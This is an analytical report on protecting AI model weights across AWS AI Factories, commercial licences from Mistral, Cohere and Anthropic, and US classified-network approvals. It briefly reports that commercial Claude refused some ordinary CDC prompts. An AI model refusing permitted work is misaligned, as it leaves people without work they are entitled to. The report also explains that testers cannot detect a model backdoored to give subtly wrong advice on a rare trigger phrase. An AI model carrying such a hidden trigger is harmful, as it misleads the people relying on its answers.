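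The protection also depends on firmware that AWS writes. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the company can update the critical control firmware on the cards while they are running. This lets AWS close security holes quickly, but AWS could also install different firmware by choice or under a court order. Nitro therefore protects a customer better against a curious AWS employee than against AWS itself. Remote attestation could help customers notice such a change. AWS introduced a form of it for its virtual machines in 2025, but doesn't say in its AI Factories FAQ whether customers can use it to check the servers that run Claude.

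### Does Nitro keep the weights from the customer?

Almost everything AWS says about Nitro concerns the customer's data. Wilson comes closest to the developer's concern in saying that inference must not expose "inputs or model weights to operators", but in an AI Factory the operator is AWS. Wilson elsewhere includes "your own administrators" among the people a customer may want to guard against, but that protection is also for the customer.

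The design probably keeps the weights out of reach of the customer's software. The customer can send requests to Bedrock but can't log in to the host that runs it. If the customer rents other servers in the same AI Factory, the hypervisor separates them from the ones that run Claude. The customer's administrator would have to exploit a flaw in Nitro or Bedrock to copy the weights.

Physical access is harder to judge because Wilson doesn't specify which physical attacks the security chip stops, or whether they include a probe on the memory modules like the one in *TEE.fail*. AWS has an advantage over the seller of a sealed appliance because the bank's employees have no ordinary reason to open an AWS rack, and AWS can watch for servers that go offline unexpectedly. But the bank controls the doors and cameras. AWS says it assesses each data centre against its own infrastructure standards, but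 a site that passes could still have a dishonest owner.

### Who has checked Nitro?

Wilson's slide on independent validation lists four items. Three are AWS's own work: a 2022 design paper, a 2026 technical paper and the company's service terms. The other is a review by NCC Group, a British security consultancy. According to Redford's *Public Report* (2023), AWS engaged NCC in late 2022 to examine Nitro's architecture and specific claims about its management interfaces. The French edition of NCC Group's report, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, is dated April 2023, more than three and a half years before v7.

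AWS quotes NCC as finding "no gaps" in the design that would compromise AWS's claims, including the claim that a cloud provider's employee cannot log in to the host. This design review is good evidence that AWS designed the system as it says, but weaker evidence about every machine AWS has built since. The claims AWS cites also concern its own staff rather than a customer trying to read model weights.

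A newer paper, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi), describes a small hypervisor component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. AWS proved mathematically that the component keeps each machine's data private during the core operations of starting, running and shutting down a machine. A computer has checked the proof, which is 330,000 lines long. Within its limits, the proof gives stronger assurance than ordinary testing, which can cover only some of the possible situations.

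AWS has released the component on servers with its Graviton5 processor, a general-purpose chip rather than an AI accelerator. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, so it doesn't cover hardware tampering. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs. Cornelißen looked for an independent audit of Zero Operator Access and found none. NCC's review provides some independent assurance for older versions of Nitro, but not for v7 in a customer's building.

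### Hosting without control

AWS can work with the customer on "nationality or security clearance requirements for local personnel", restrict access to named AWS accounts, and set up programmes to monitor and audit access to data. These are not standard features, so the customer has to negotiate them. The word "local" leaves it unclear whether a nationality rule covers engineers who manage the system remotely. A government that wants only its own citizens to administer the machines would need a contract that covers both local and remote staff.

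KBY Technologies points out that AWS's staff and the customer's staff have to share a building. The customer therefore needs rules for escorts and night-time repairs. The customer may want to search a technician's bag, while AWS has reason to insist that nobody else touches a faulty server.

Cornelißen's main objection is that AWS and Anthropic keep control of a system installed in the customer's own building. The customer pays for the space and power, but AWS operates the machines, and the two companies decide which models run on them. The customer also remains exposed to American law, including the CLOUD Act. This objection is hard to answer if the customer wants independence from its suppliers.

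The best reply is that Anthropic would probably not have agreed to a looser arrangement. If customers administered the machines, Anthropic would have to trust the system administrators of every bank and ministry that bought one. With AWS administering them, it can rely on one company that already holds its weights and has a large business to lose. Amazon's remark about Nitro v7 supports this explanation, although Amazon has an interest in crediting its own hardware. More independent evidence comes from Google, which insists on operating Gemini itself behind an air gap.

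## What customers promise in commercial contracts

In the AWS and Google products, the supplier's staff or hardware keeps the customer from accessing the weights. Two smaller developers, Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto, sell customer-run licences. The customer holds the weight files, so the contract has to protect them instead. Both companies publish standard terms for these licences, but a large bank or ministry can usually negotiate changes, so the terms a given customer signs may differ.

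### Who contracts with whom

A customer that buys through a reseller usually ends up with two contracts. Cohere's Client License Agreement, last updated in July 2026, covers customers who get its models from a reseller or on equipment that a reseller supplies. The customer pays the reseller and goes to it for support, but also enters a contract with Cohere when it first uses the software. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) are similar. They end automatically if Mistral's agreement with the reseller ends, so a customer could lose its licence because of a dispute between those two companies.

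Customers who buy directly from Mistral sign an order form. Mistral's general commercial terms then apply, together with a supplement for models on customers' own infrastructure (Mistral AI, 2026).

AWS promises AI Factory customers access to leading models "without the need to negotiate separate agreements with individual model providers". According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock, and anyone who uses Claude there agrees to Anthropic's commercial terms. AWS Marketplace's *OpenAI GPT-5.5 (Amazon Bedrock Edition)* names OpenAI as the seller and requires subscribers to accept OpenAI's licence, even though AWS handles procurement and billing. Customers using these models therefore still have an agreement with the developer, but on standard terms rather than negotiated ones. By contrast, AWS itself sells Mistral's models on Bedrock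 and adds Mistral's conditions to its own.

AWS doesn't say in its FAQ whether the same model terms apply inside an AI Factory. They probably do, since the models run through Bedrock, though a customer may have to accept additional terms. If Akbank used Claude on those terms, it would contract with Anthropic's American company, because the Irish one serves only the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Disputes the two couldn't settle informally would go to arbitration in San Francisco.

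A third contract, between AWS and Anthropic, is secret but presumably contains the security requirements that Amazon says AWS meets. In an AI Factory, AWS is therefore responsible to Anthropic for protecting the weights, and the bank's main duty to Anthropic is to use Claude properly. Any promises the bank makes about its doors and cameras are probably in its own agreement with AWS.

### Sites, users and copies

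Cohere licenses its models for the customer's "internal business purposes", for use by employees and contractors. It forbids access from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria, and counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China. A Toronto bank would breach this clause if an employee visiting Hong Kong logged in to a model hosted at the bank's head office.

Mistral gives customers more freedom. They can build the model into products for their own clients, but can't sell it "as a standalone product" without permission. Neither developer names a particular building in its standard terms, so a customer could apparently move the model from one of its data centres to another unless the order form says otherwise.

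Cohere also bars the customer from reselling the model or making it available to any third party. An outside consultant may use the model while working for the bank, but the bank is in breach if the consultant takes a copy to use for other clients. Mistral relies more on its confidentiality clause to prevent this. Google doesn't let air-gapped customers download Gemini.

Mistral doesn't limit the number of copies a customer may keep for itself. Cohere includes one instance of each model needed to run North, its platform for AI agents. Both sets of terms are unclear about backups, and each backup is another copy that someone has to protect and eventually delete.

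### Reverse engineering and rival models

Mistral forbids "model extraction or stealing attacks". In an extraction attack, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains an imitation on the answers. This clause matters most when customers can't access the weights. Customers who have the weights can copy them directly, so the rules on copying and confidentiality matter more for them.

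Mistral also prohibits "vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of its products. A bank's security team would normally want to run such tests before connecting a new system to customer records. It should get written permission first, because the tests could otherwise breach the licence.

Cohere forbids customers to modify its products, and its definition of modification includes "customizations" and "derivative works". This seems to prohibit fine-tuning, meaning further training on the customer's own data, unless the customer's terms with the reseller allow it. Mistral lets customers adapt its models in authorised ways, but the adapted version stays subject to the licence.

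Cohere has the broadest ban on building rival models. Customers may not use its models or their answers to build a competing product, and Cohere gives "generating training data for large language models" as an example. A telephone company that used 100,000 collected answers to train a small model for the same job would probably be in breach, even if it never sold the new model. Anthropic forbids using its service "to build a competing product or service", including to train competing models. Under those terms, the telephone company could argue that an in-house tool doesn't compete with anyone. The restrictions in Mistral's partner terms don't include a ban on training rival models.

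### Protecting the weights and reporting a leak

Mistral calls a subscription that gives the customer the weights "Specific Access". It describes the weights as "highly confidential" and requires customers to protect them with at least reasonable care, and at least as strictly as they protect their own secrets of similar sensitivity. A trading firm that keeps its algorithms on isolated machines would have to do the same for Mistral's weights. The standard is lower for a company that is careless with its own secrets. The clause doesn't specify encryption, access logs or any recognised security standard. Mistral advises direct customers on setting up their systems, but describes this advice as "recommendations only".

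Cohere's agreement specifies even less. It makes the customer "solely responsible" for the security of its own environment. It never mentions weights by name and protects them only as part of Cohere's products, which it treats as confidential information. Yet the customer almost certainly has the weights on its disks. Cohere's *Private Deployment* explains that customers use a licence key to download containers, which are packages of software and what it needs to run. Customers run the containers themselves, on hardware they have bought if the installation is on-premises.

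Mistral watermarks each copy it hands over so it can trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it. Mistral says the mark doesn't give it access to the copy or the customer's data.

A direct customer of Mistral must notify the company's legal department "immediately" if it knows of or suspects a leak of the model's files, giving the time, the model affected, the likely impact and its response. The customer must also take any other steps Mistral reasonably requests, at its own expense. Customers who bought through a partner must report an actual leak immediately, and "promptly" report an incident that could lead to one. Mistral sets no number of hours in either case, but if an administrator discovered on a Friday evening that somebody had copied the files to an unknown machine, waiting until Monday to report it would be hard to defend.

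A Cohere customer in the same position has no explicit duty to tell Cohere. Anthropic's Bedrock customers must promptly report a compromised account, but since they don't hold the weights, their terms don't cover the theft of weight files.

Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) sets the only deadline in hours, giving customers 48 hours to report a "Serious Incident" involving a model in the EU AI Act's systemic-risk category. The Act uses that phrase for events such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a stolen file might not count until someone used it to cause harm.

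### Usage reports and audits

If a direct customer's subscription limits the number of seats, pages or servers, Mistral requires a count within five days of the end of each quarter. Cohere also requires usage reports, on its own form, but doesn't ask for confidential material from prompts or answers. These reports help the developer bill correctly, but they contain little about what people use the model for and nothing about a copy the customer has lost or hidden.

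Mistral may audit a direct customer once a year, with ten business days' notice, and the customer must give access to its premises and computer systems. Customers of resellers get thirty business days' notice, and a third party without competing interests must carry out the audit. That audit covers compliance with the licence and the deletion rules, but doesn't expressly cover the separate clause on protecting weights. Customers who got the model through a cloud provider face no audit under these terms, even if they run it on their own machines.

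Cohere must give ten days' notice of an audit, and its terms don't limit it to one audit a year. It may inspect the customer's "use" of its products during business hours, but the terms don't explicitly grant a right to search the computers. Both developers can still audit for a year after the contract ends.

These clauses resemble those in ordinary business software licences, where the vendor mostly worries about customers using more than they have paid for. If Mistral finds unauthorised use, it can require the customer to pay the missing fees or destroy the extra copies. An auditor has a good chance of finding a forgotten test server, but a dishonest customer with six weeks' warning can move an illicit copy elsewhere.

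### Deletion at the end

When Mistral's partner terms end, the customer has seven days to destroy every copy of the model on its own infrastructure and certify the destruction. Cohere allows five calendar days, and the customer must certify the deletion only if Cohere asks. Anthropic's Bedrock customers lose access, and they must destroy any other confidential information on request.

Mistral's rule also covers models that the customer has customised. If the partner terms ended, a hospital that had spent a year fine-tuning a model on its own notes would keep the notes and the model's past answers, but would have to destroy the tuned model. The terms can end through no fault of the hospital, so this is a substantial risk for a gain of a few points of accuracy.

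Most breaches of the deletion rule would probably be accidents. A large organisation may have the files on backup tapes, at a disaster-recovery site or on an engineer's test machine, and the person who signs the certificate may not know about all of them. Having to sign at least gives that person a reason to check. A knowingly false certificate would also help the developer in court, since Mistral's terms do not cap liability for fraud.

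### Liability for a leak

Mistral's partner terms cap Mistral's liability to the customer at twelve months' fees but don't cap the customer's liability to Mistral. They also state that nothing limits either side's liability for breaching the licence, the restrictions or the confidentiality clause. Cohere also caps only its own liability. On paper, a company that leaked either developer's weights could owe the full amount of the loss.

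A customer who buys directly from Mistral may face much lower liability for leaking a model's weights. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause from Mistral's commercial terms of September 2026 that limits "each party's total aggregate liability" to the previous twelve months' payments. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), Mistral had removed an exception for breaches of confidentiality in August. Mistral probably wanted to limit what it would owe if it leaked a customer's data, but the cap also limits what customers would owe Mistral. ConductAtlas generates its summaries by machine, and other exceptions may still apply to leaked weights. If none does, a customer that pays €2 million a year and leaks a model that cost €200 million to train would owe at most €2 million, or 1% of the training cost.

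Anthropic's terms on Bedrock also cap each side's liability at twelve months' fees and exclude lost profits. The cap doesn't apply when one side has to cover third-party claims against the other.

The terms may also change during the contract. Cohere can amend its agreement by posting a new version on its website. Mistral used to let customers who objected to a harmful change stay on the old terms for up to a year. ConductAtlas reports that the September version of Mistral's commercial terms removed this option for most changes, so customers must accept those changes or stop using the products. A buyer who cares about a particular clause should have it written into the order form, with a statement that the order form prevails.

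### Security duties and use duties

The table compares the published duties of customers who get Mistral's or Cohere's models through a partner, or Claude through Bedrock. It doesn't cover Google's or OpenAI's licences.

| Clause | Mistral | Cohere | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Internal use and the customer's own products | Internal use, outside seven listed countries | Internal use and the customer's own products, in supported countries |
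| Transfer to others | Not as a standalone product | Forbidden | No resale without approval |
| Reverse engineering | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Avoiding use for rival models | Not required | Required, including for answers | Required |
| Security standard for weights | As strict as for the customer's own similar secrets | General duty of confidentiality | Not published |
| Notice of leaked weights | Immediately | Not required | Not published |
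| Audit | Yearly, 30 business days' notice; resellers' customers only | 10 days' notice | Not required, but the customer must answer reasonable questions |
| Usage reports | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Deletion of the model | 7 days, with a certificate | 5 days, with a certificate on request | Not published |
| Cap on the customer's liability | None | None | 12 months' fees, except for third-party claims |

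"Not published" marks matters that AWS and Anthropic have presumably settled in private, since AWS holds the weights.

Some of these duties protect the weights, and others forbid misuse of the model. Cohere and Anthropic cover misuse in more detail than protection of the weights. Both require customers to follow a usage policy. Anthropic also sets rules on supported countries and can ask customers to verify their identity and how they use the service. Cohere also forbids uses that harm its reputation. This emphasis on misuse makes sense for Anthropic, because Bedrock customers don't hold the weights, but it makes less sense for Cohere, whose customers do.

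Mistral gives customers who run its models on their own machines clearer instructions about guarding the models than about what they may do with them. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* notes that Mistral's usage policy excludes models on customer or partner infrastructure. The partner terms tell customers to obey Mistral's policies, but that adds little if the usage policy doesn't apply. Customers must still obey the law, follow special rules on voice cloning, and cooperate on safety measures for models in the AI Act's systemic-risk category.

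### When the weights are already public

A leak of a model's weights matters much less if anyone can already download them. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 are closed, and so was Mistral Medium 3, which Mistral offered for self-hosting in 2025 without publishing its weights. ConductAtlas' *Modified MIT License for Open Weights* lists the weights of that model's successor, Mistral Medium 3.5, as public under a modified version of the MIT open-source licence.

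Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) gives no rights to companies with worldwide monthly revenue above $20 million. If the same limit applies to Medium 3.5, a large bank can download the files but must pay for a separate licence to use them, perhaps with support included. Because the unmodified weights are already public, a leak would do Mistral little harm. It might not be a breach either, since Mistral's general confidentiality clause excludes public information.

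Other models fall in between. Cohere has published the weights of several Command models, including Command R and Command A, for non-commercial use, and sells commercial rights separately. Mistral has released some models under a research licence with a similar purpose. In its guide to these licences, IntuitionLabs advises companies to check the terms for each model version, since one developer may use several licences. A buyer should also ask whether its copy is identical to the public one, because the confidentiality clause applies in full if the developer has added unpublished training.

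### What a court can do after a leak

Contract remedies take weeks or longer, while copying a model can take hours. Mistral gives a customer in material breach 30 days to fix the breach before it can terminate the contract for that reason, and Cohere gives 14 days. Both developers can suspend a customer sooner, but suspension doesn't affect an unauthorized copy on someone else's server.

To win damages, the developer has to show which customer leaked the model and how much the leak cost. A watermark that survives in the leaked copy helps identify the customer. The loss is difficult to prove because many people who run a stolen copy would never have paid for a licence, and the developer still has the original. Even if the court awards a large sum, the developer can collect only what the customer can pay. With an uncapped liability clause, the developer could bankrupt a small legal-software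 company and would probably still recover little of the award.

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can be more useful. Luma, whose models AWS also offers on Bedrock, has customers acknowledge that damages alone may be "an insufficient remedy" for leaked secrets. Cohere reserves the right to seek injunctions in any appropriate country, and Anthropic's arbitration clause leaves both sides free to seek similar relief. A judge can order a former customer to delete any copy it has kept and punish it for refusing, but can't do much about anonymous users who have downloaded the model from a file-sharing site. By then the developer may also have lost trade-secret protection, which generally depends on the information staying secret.

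Contracts can still prevent leaks, because most companies would rather avoid litigation. A bank that lost a developer's weights would have to explain the loss to its regulator, and other developers might refuse to supply it. The bank's lawyers will notice an uncapped liability clause before it signs, which should help its security team get funding. Keeping a copy after the licence ends also isn't worth the risk for most customers, because the model soon falls behind newer releases and they can't openly ask for support or updates.

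This deterrence is probably strong enough to keep an established company from cheating. It does much less to deter a departing employee, a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, none of which signed the contract. Against them, the developer depends on how well the customer guards the files, and Cohere's standard terms leave that protection almost entirely to the customer.

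## How a model is approved for classified networks

A commercial licence leaves most security details to the customer. US agencies have less freedom when they put a model on a classified network, because officials must first approve the company, the computers and the people who run them. The rules were written to protect the government's data rather than the developer's weights, but the same guards, locks and logs help protect both.

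### Clearing the company and its staff

A developer that will itself handle classified information needs a facility clearance, which applies to the company rather than to a building. Investigators examine who owns and controls the company, paying particular attention to foreign investors. Its senior managers also need personal clearances. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, which can't apply on its own.

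The best public record of the process comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over its supply-chain-risk designation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's vetting agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months. The court based this account on Anthropic's statements, which the government did not dispute.

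Employees who will see classified information also need clearances, which involve checks on matters such as debts, foreign contacts and criminal records. The government argued that Anthropic's foreign employees were a security risk. An Anthropic witness named Ramasamy replied that the company's personnel go through the standard government vetting, according to AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals*. In another filing, quoted by longform.social, Anthropic said its staff still held their clearances after the Pentagon threatened to blacklist the company.

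Clearances also give the weights some protection, because they screen for large debts and hidden foreign ties, which make a person more likely to steal. But only staff who work with government secrets need a clearance, so engineers who train Claude on Anthropic's commercial systems can presumably access its weights without one.

### What data each approval allows

Computer systems need their own approvals, and the names differ by agency. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, sets common security standards for cloud services that federal agencies use. The Defense Department adds a scale of Impact Levels (IL). Intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503).

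| Approval | Most sensitive data it allows |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | Unclassified data whose loss could do severe harm, such as police or health records |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel files |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret |
| ICD 503 | Whatever the agency authorizes for that system, up to Top Secret |

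Despite its name, FedRAMP High approval doesn't cover any classified data. Unlike the others, ICD 503 sets out how an intelligence agency should weigh a system's risks, and a senior official then decides what data the system may hold. The Pentagon has also begun to use the term IL7, which DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) describes as covering Top Secret and other highly sensitive information.

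A supplier can get approval for a higher level before a lower one. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, got its Top Secret approval in January 2025 and its Secret approval in February.

### Claude Gov's approvals

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. That year Anthropic became the first frontier developer to evaluate a model with the Energy Department in a Top Secret environment, according to its filing. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers.

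In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which shows why an agency might need a dedicated model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Claude Gov, Anthropic's dedicated model for government, also came with a looser usage policy and more limited monitoring than the commercial version.

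According to the court, Claude received authorization for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 work in June 2025. In July the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to offer Claude to all three branches of government. The Pentagon agreement did not approve Claude for any network. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements of the same size that summer.

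All the system approvals on the court's list are for unclassified data. But DefenseScoop reports that Claude was then the only one of the four companies' models in the Pentagon's classified workflows, through a partnership with the defence software company Palantir. Palantir's platform probably held the classified authorization, with Claude running inside it. This would also explain how agencies could use Claude so early, regardless of when Anthropic received its own clearance. The court doesn't give that date.

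### Getting the files inside

Developers normally rely on a partner's authorization, because few want to build a classified data centre. They give the model to a cloud company or contractor that already runs an approved system, and that system's guards, locks and network controls then protect the model. The court found that Anthropic's role was "limited to providing the model" to the Pentagon or a main contractor.

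Staff typically use a drive to carry the files onto an isolated network, as they do with updates for Google's air-gapped racks, or send them through a device that passes data in only one direction. A drive that has been in a classified machine usually can't leave without a formal review, and many agencies destroy used drives.

*What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article, describes such a delivery to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. According to a passage of the article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model.

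### Testing the model

The cloud provider and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it for operational use. They check its security, give it prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. OpenAI went through something similar for unclassified work. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports "months of security testing".

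Testing of this kind works well for finding factual errors, refusals of ordinary military questions and obvious slant, but poorly for ruling out hidden faults. If someone had trained a model to give subtly wrong advice only when the prompt contained a rare phrase, testers who didn't know the phrase could run a million prompts and see nothing unusual.

In the memo that justified Anthropic's designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called Claude a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The court noted that the government never explained in the record why its own testing would miss them. That criticism is fair, but Michael was right that testing has limits. The same limits apply to Claude's rivals, including the models that replaced it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

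### Signing the authorization

In addition to the tests of the model, assessors examine the system around it against a list of controls, which has about 400 items for FedRAMP High. They read the operator's security plan, interview staff, scan for known flaws and try to break in. They check, for instance, how quickly the operator cancels a departing employee's account and whether anyone reads the logs. They record the weaknesses they find, and the operator has to say when it will fix each one.

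An official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if so, signs the authorization to operate. For cloud services used by the Pentagon, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) first issues a provisional authorization. Military organisations rely on this when they authorize their own systems, so they don't have to inspect the data centre again.

OpenAI's models show how long approval can take. GPT-4 was in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud by May 2024, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025). Azure OpenAI Service received FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approval in September 2024. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announced the ICD 503 authorization in January 2025, by which time the newer GPT-4o was available. DISA's IL6 approval in February 2025 meant the service was authorized for all U.S.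 government data classification levels, according to Phillips's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025).

An authorization covers particular services, so an agency can't tell from a product's name alone what it may use. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists the scope of Google's IL6 authorization component by component, and an agency can check it for a particular Gemini feature. Microsoft's announcements name Azure OpenAI as a service, so a customer would have to ask which models it offers in each cloud.

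### Releasing it to users

Agencies often turn on features in stages after authorization. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with Gemini, and 1.3 million people had used it by May 2026. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, both cleared at IL5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The military's ChatGPT started with chat, files, projects and customised assistants, and the Pentagon said more features would follow.

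Some users find the approved versions much less useful than the ordinary ones. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home could equal four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no programming interface and no way to build agents. The Pentagon had already reported in May that the platform had hundreds of thousands of agents. The official and the Pentagon may have meant different things by "agents", or some users may have had access that others lacked.

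### OpenAI at Los Alamos

In the Microsoft arrangement, OpenAI's weights stay in a cloud that Microsoft runs, whereas at Los Alamos they went to the government's own supercomputer, Venado. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* set out a plan to work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model" for researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 was running on Venado, which has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor-and-GPU chips and was by then on a classified network.

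The laboratory says Venado moved to that network "earlier this year", while Keating says it moved in August. If Keating is right, the weights arrived three months before the machine was classified, which may be why OpenAI provided so much security of its own. The move cut off several unclassified research projects. Los Alamos planned two new supercomputers for summer 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science.

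Energy Department officials authorize the systems that hold nuclear-weapons data, so Venado's approval didn't depend on the Pentagon's Impact Levels. In its announcement, the laboratory doesn't mention any technical barrier between its administrators and OpenAI's weights. Of the deployments described so far, Venado's looks most like a customer-run licence.

### Who has classified agreements now

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks. The official list has eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. They include model developers, cloud companies and a chip maker, so they won't all supply the same thing. Press counts differ from the official list. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) listed six companies and mentioned Google separately, and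 Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) listed seven.

An agreement does not by itself authorize a company on classified networks. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies were already authorized or some were still seeking authorization, and the Pentagon didn't answer its questions.

xAI's position is the hardest to pin down. Its Grok models now reach the Pentagon through Starshield AI, and the company that signed in May was SpaceX, which xAI had joined in February. No public document names a Secret or Top Secret authorization for Grok. But Michael told reporters in September that users of Maven, Palantir's military software, found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude. He was discussing the replacement of Claude on classified systems, so Grok is very probably running on at least one.

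Google's approvals are clearer for the hardware than for Gemini. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* covers an earlier version of its air-gapped system, which was authorized to host Secret and Top Secret work for intelligence agencies and Top Secret work for the Pentagon. Google Cloud later announced IL6 approval for the air-gapped racks and a smaller appliance. Google says Gemini is available on the authorized racks but doesn't say which version runs at which level.

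| Developer | Route to classified data | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Palantir's platform | The Pentagon expected to finish removing Claude by the end of September |
| OpenAI | Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds; Venado | In use on Maven; May agreement; IL5 on GenAI.mil |
| Google | Its own air-gapped hardware | Hardware authorized to Top Secret; May agreement; IL5 on GenAI.mil |
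| xAI | Not published | Apparently in use on Maven; May agreement through SpaceX; IL5 on GenAI.mil |

Anthropic lost its place on classified networks without failing a security test. A Pentagon memo of 5 March 2026 gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved. The California court had ruled the supply chain risk designation unlawful two weeks earlier, but a federal appeals court later upheld a parallel designation under another law. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026).

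### Mythos in GovCloud

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic was offering its strongest cybersecurity model to other government users. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that Claude Mythos 5.2 was available in AWS GovCloud. GovCloud is a dedicated cloud region for sensitive government work, but it isn't a classified network, so Secret files aren't allowed there.

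Customers must meet conditions for both GovCloud and Mythos. GovCloud suits data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which restrict foreigners' access to technical information about weapons, so US citizens operate the region. A security team in GovCloud must also apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program before using Mythos, because a model that finds security holes for defenders can also find them for attackers. Organisations in an earlier limited programme reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026.

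The government vets the supplier in the classified approvals, and with Mythos, Anthropic also vets the government customer. Anthropic's check concerns misuse of the model rather than theft of the weights. It relies on AWS to prevent theft, and AWS's citizenship rule for GovCloud staff limits who could get near the weights as well as the data.

### Which controls also protect the weights

An authorizing official judges how much harm the government would suffer if something went wrong. The developer's loss of a trade secret carries little weight in that judgment, so the developer benefits mainly from controls that would be in place anyway.

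| Control | Protects weights from outside thieves? | Protects weights from the system's own administrators? |
|---|---|---|
| No connection to outside networks | Yes | Partly; they can still copy files within the network |
| Guards, locked rooms and limits on drives | Yes | Yes, if the guards enforce them |
| Staff clearances | Partly, by making it harder to recruit an insider | Partly, by screening out risky people |
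| Encrypted disks | Yes | No, if administrators hold the keys |
| Access rules and logs | Yes | Only if somebody restricts the weight files and reads the logs |
| Tests of the model's answers | No | No |
| Keeping the developer away from prompts | No | No |

A classified network is probably a worse target for an outsider trying to steal a model's weights than the developer's own systems. A foreign hacker can't reach an isolated machine over the internet, and a terabyte of weights is far too much to extract through the small leaks that sometimes cross an air gap. The developer's commercial systems hold the same or closely related weights, and thousands of people and machines connect to those systems every day.

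An administrator on a classified network who wants to sell a copy of the model weights has a harder job than one at an ordinary company. Searches and drive controls make it risky to carry anything out, and prison is a stronger deterrent than dismissal. But these controls depend on how well people apply them, and staff may watch intelligence reports more closely than model files. A developer could ask the operator to treat the weights as restricted data, with a short list of people allowed to open them and an alarm on any large copy. This would take few extra resources, since the operator already has the tools.

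Denying the developer access to a classified deployment protects the government's prompts but makes theft of the model's weights harder to detect. Microsoft promises that prompts and answers in its Top Secret cloud stay inside it and are not available to OpenAI. Anthropic has no access to Claude once the model is on the Pentagon's systems. If someone there copied the weights, the developer would have to rely on the people guarding them to report it.

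How well a model is protected from the government itself depends mostly on who operates the machines. An analyst using Microsoft's Top Secret cloud sends prompts to a service and has no login to the servers behind it. Under Google's terms, Google operates air-gapped Gemini. At Los Alamos, the laboratory runs the computer. Confidential computing could reduce that difference in protection, but the standard control lists don't require it. An agency that wanted to copy a model from one of its classified networks to another would need an authorization for the second network. The authorization process would not require the agency to ask the developer, though the contract might.

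## Limits on use in defence contracts

An authorization determines which data a model may handle on a military network, but not how the military may use its answers. Limits on use come from the law, the Pentagon's own rules and any promises the military has made to the developer. In 2026 Anthropic lost its place on the Pentagon's networks in a dispute over two such promises, and OpenAI published part of the wording it had agreed to.

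### Anthropic's two bans

Defence agencies used Claude through partners such as Palantir, and those partners agreed to a usage policy that Anthropic had written for defence work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 this policy allowed more than the commercial one, including foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

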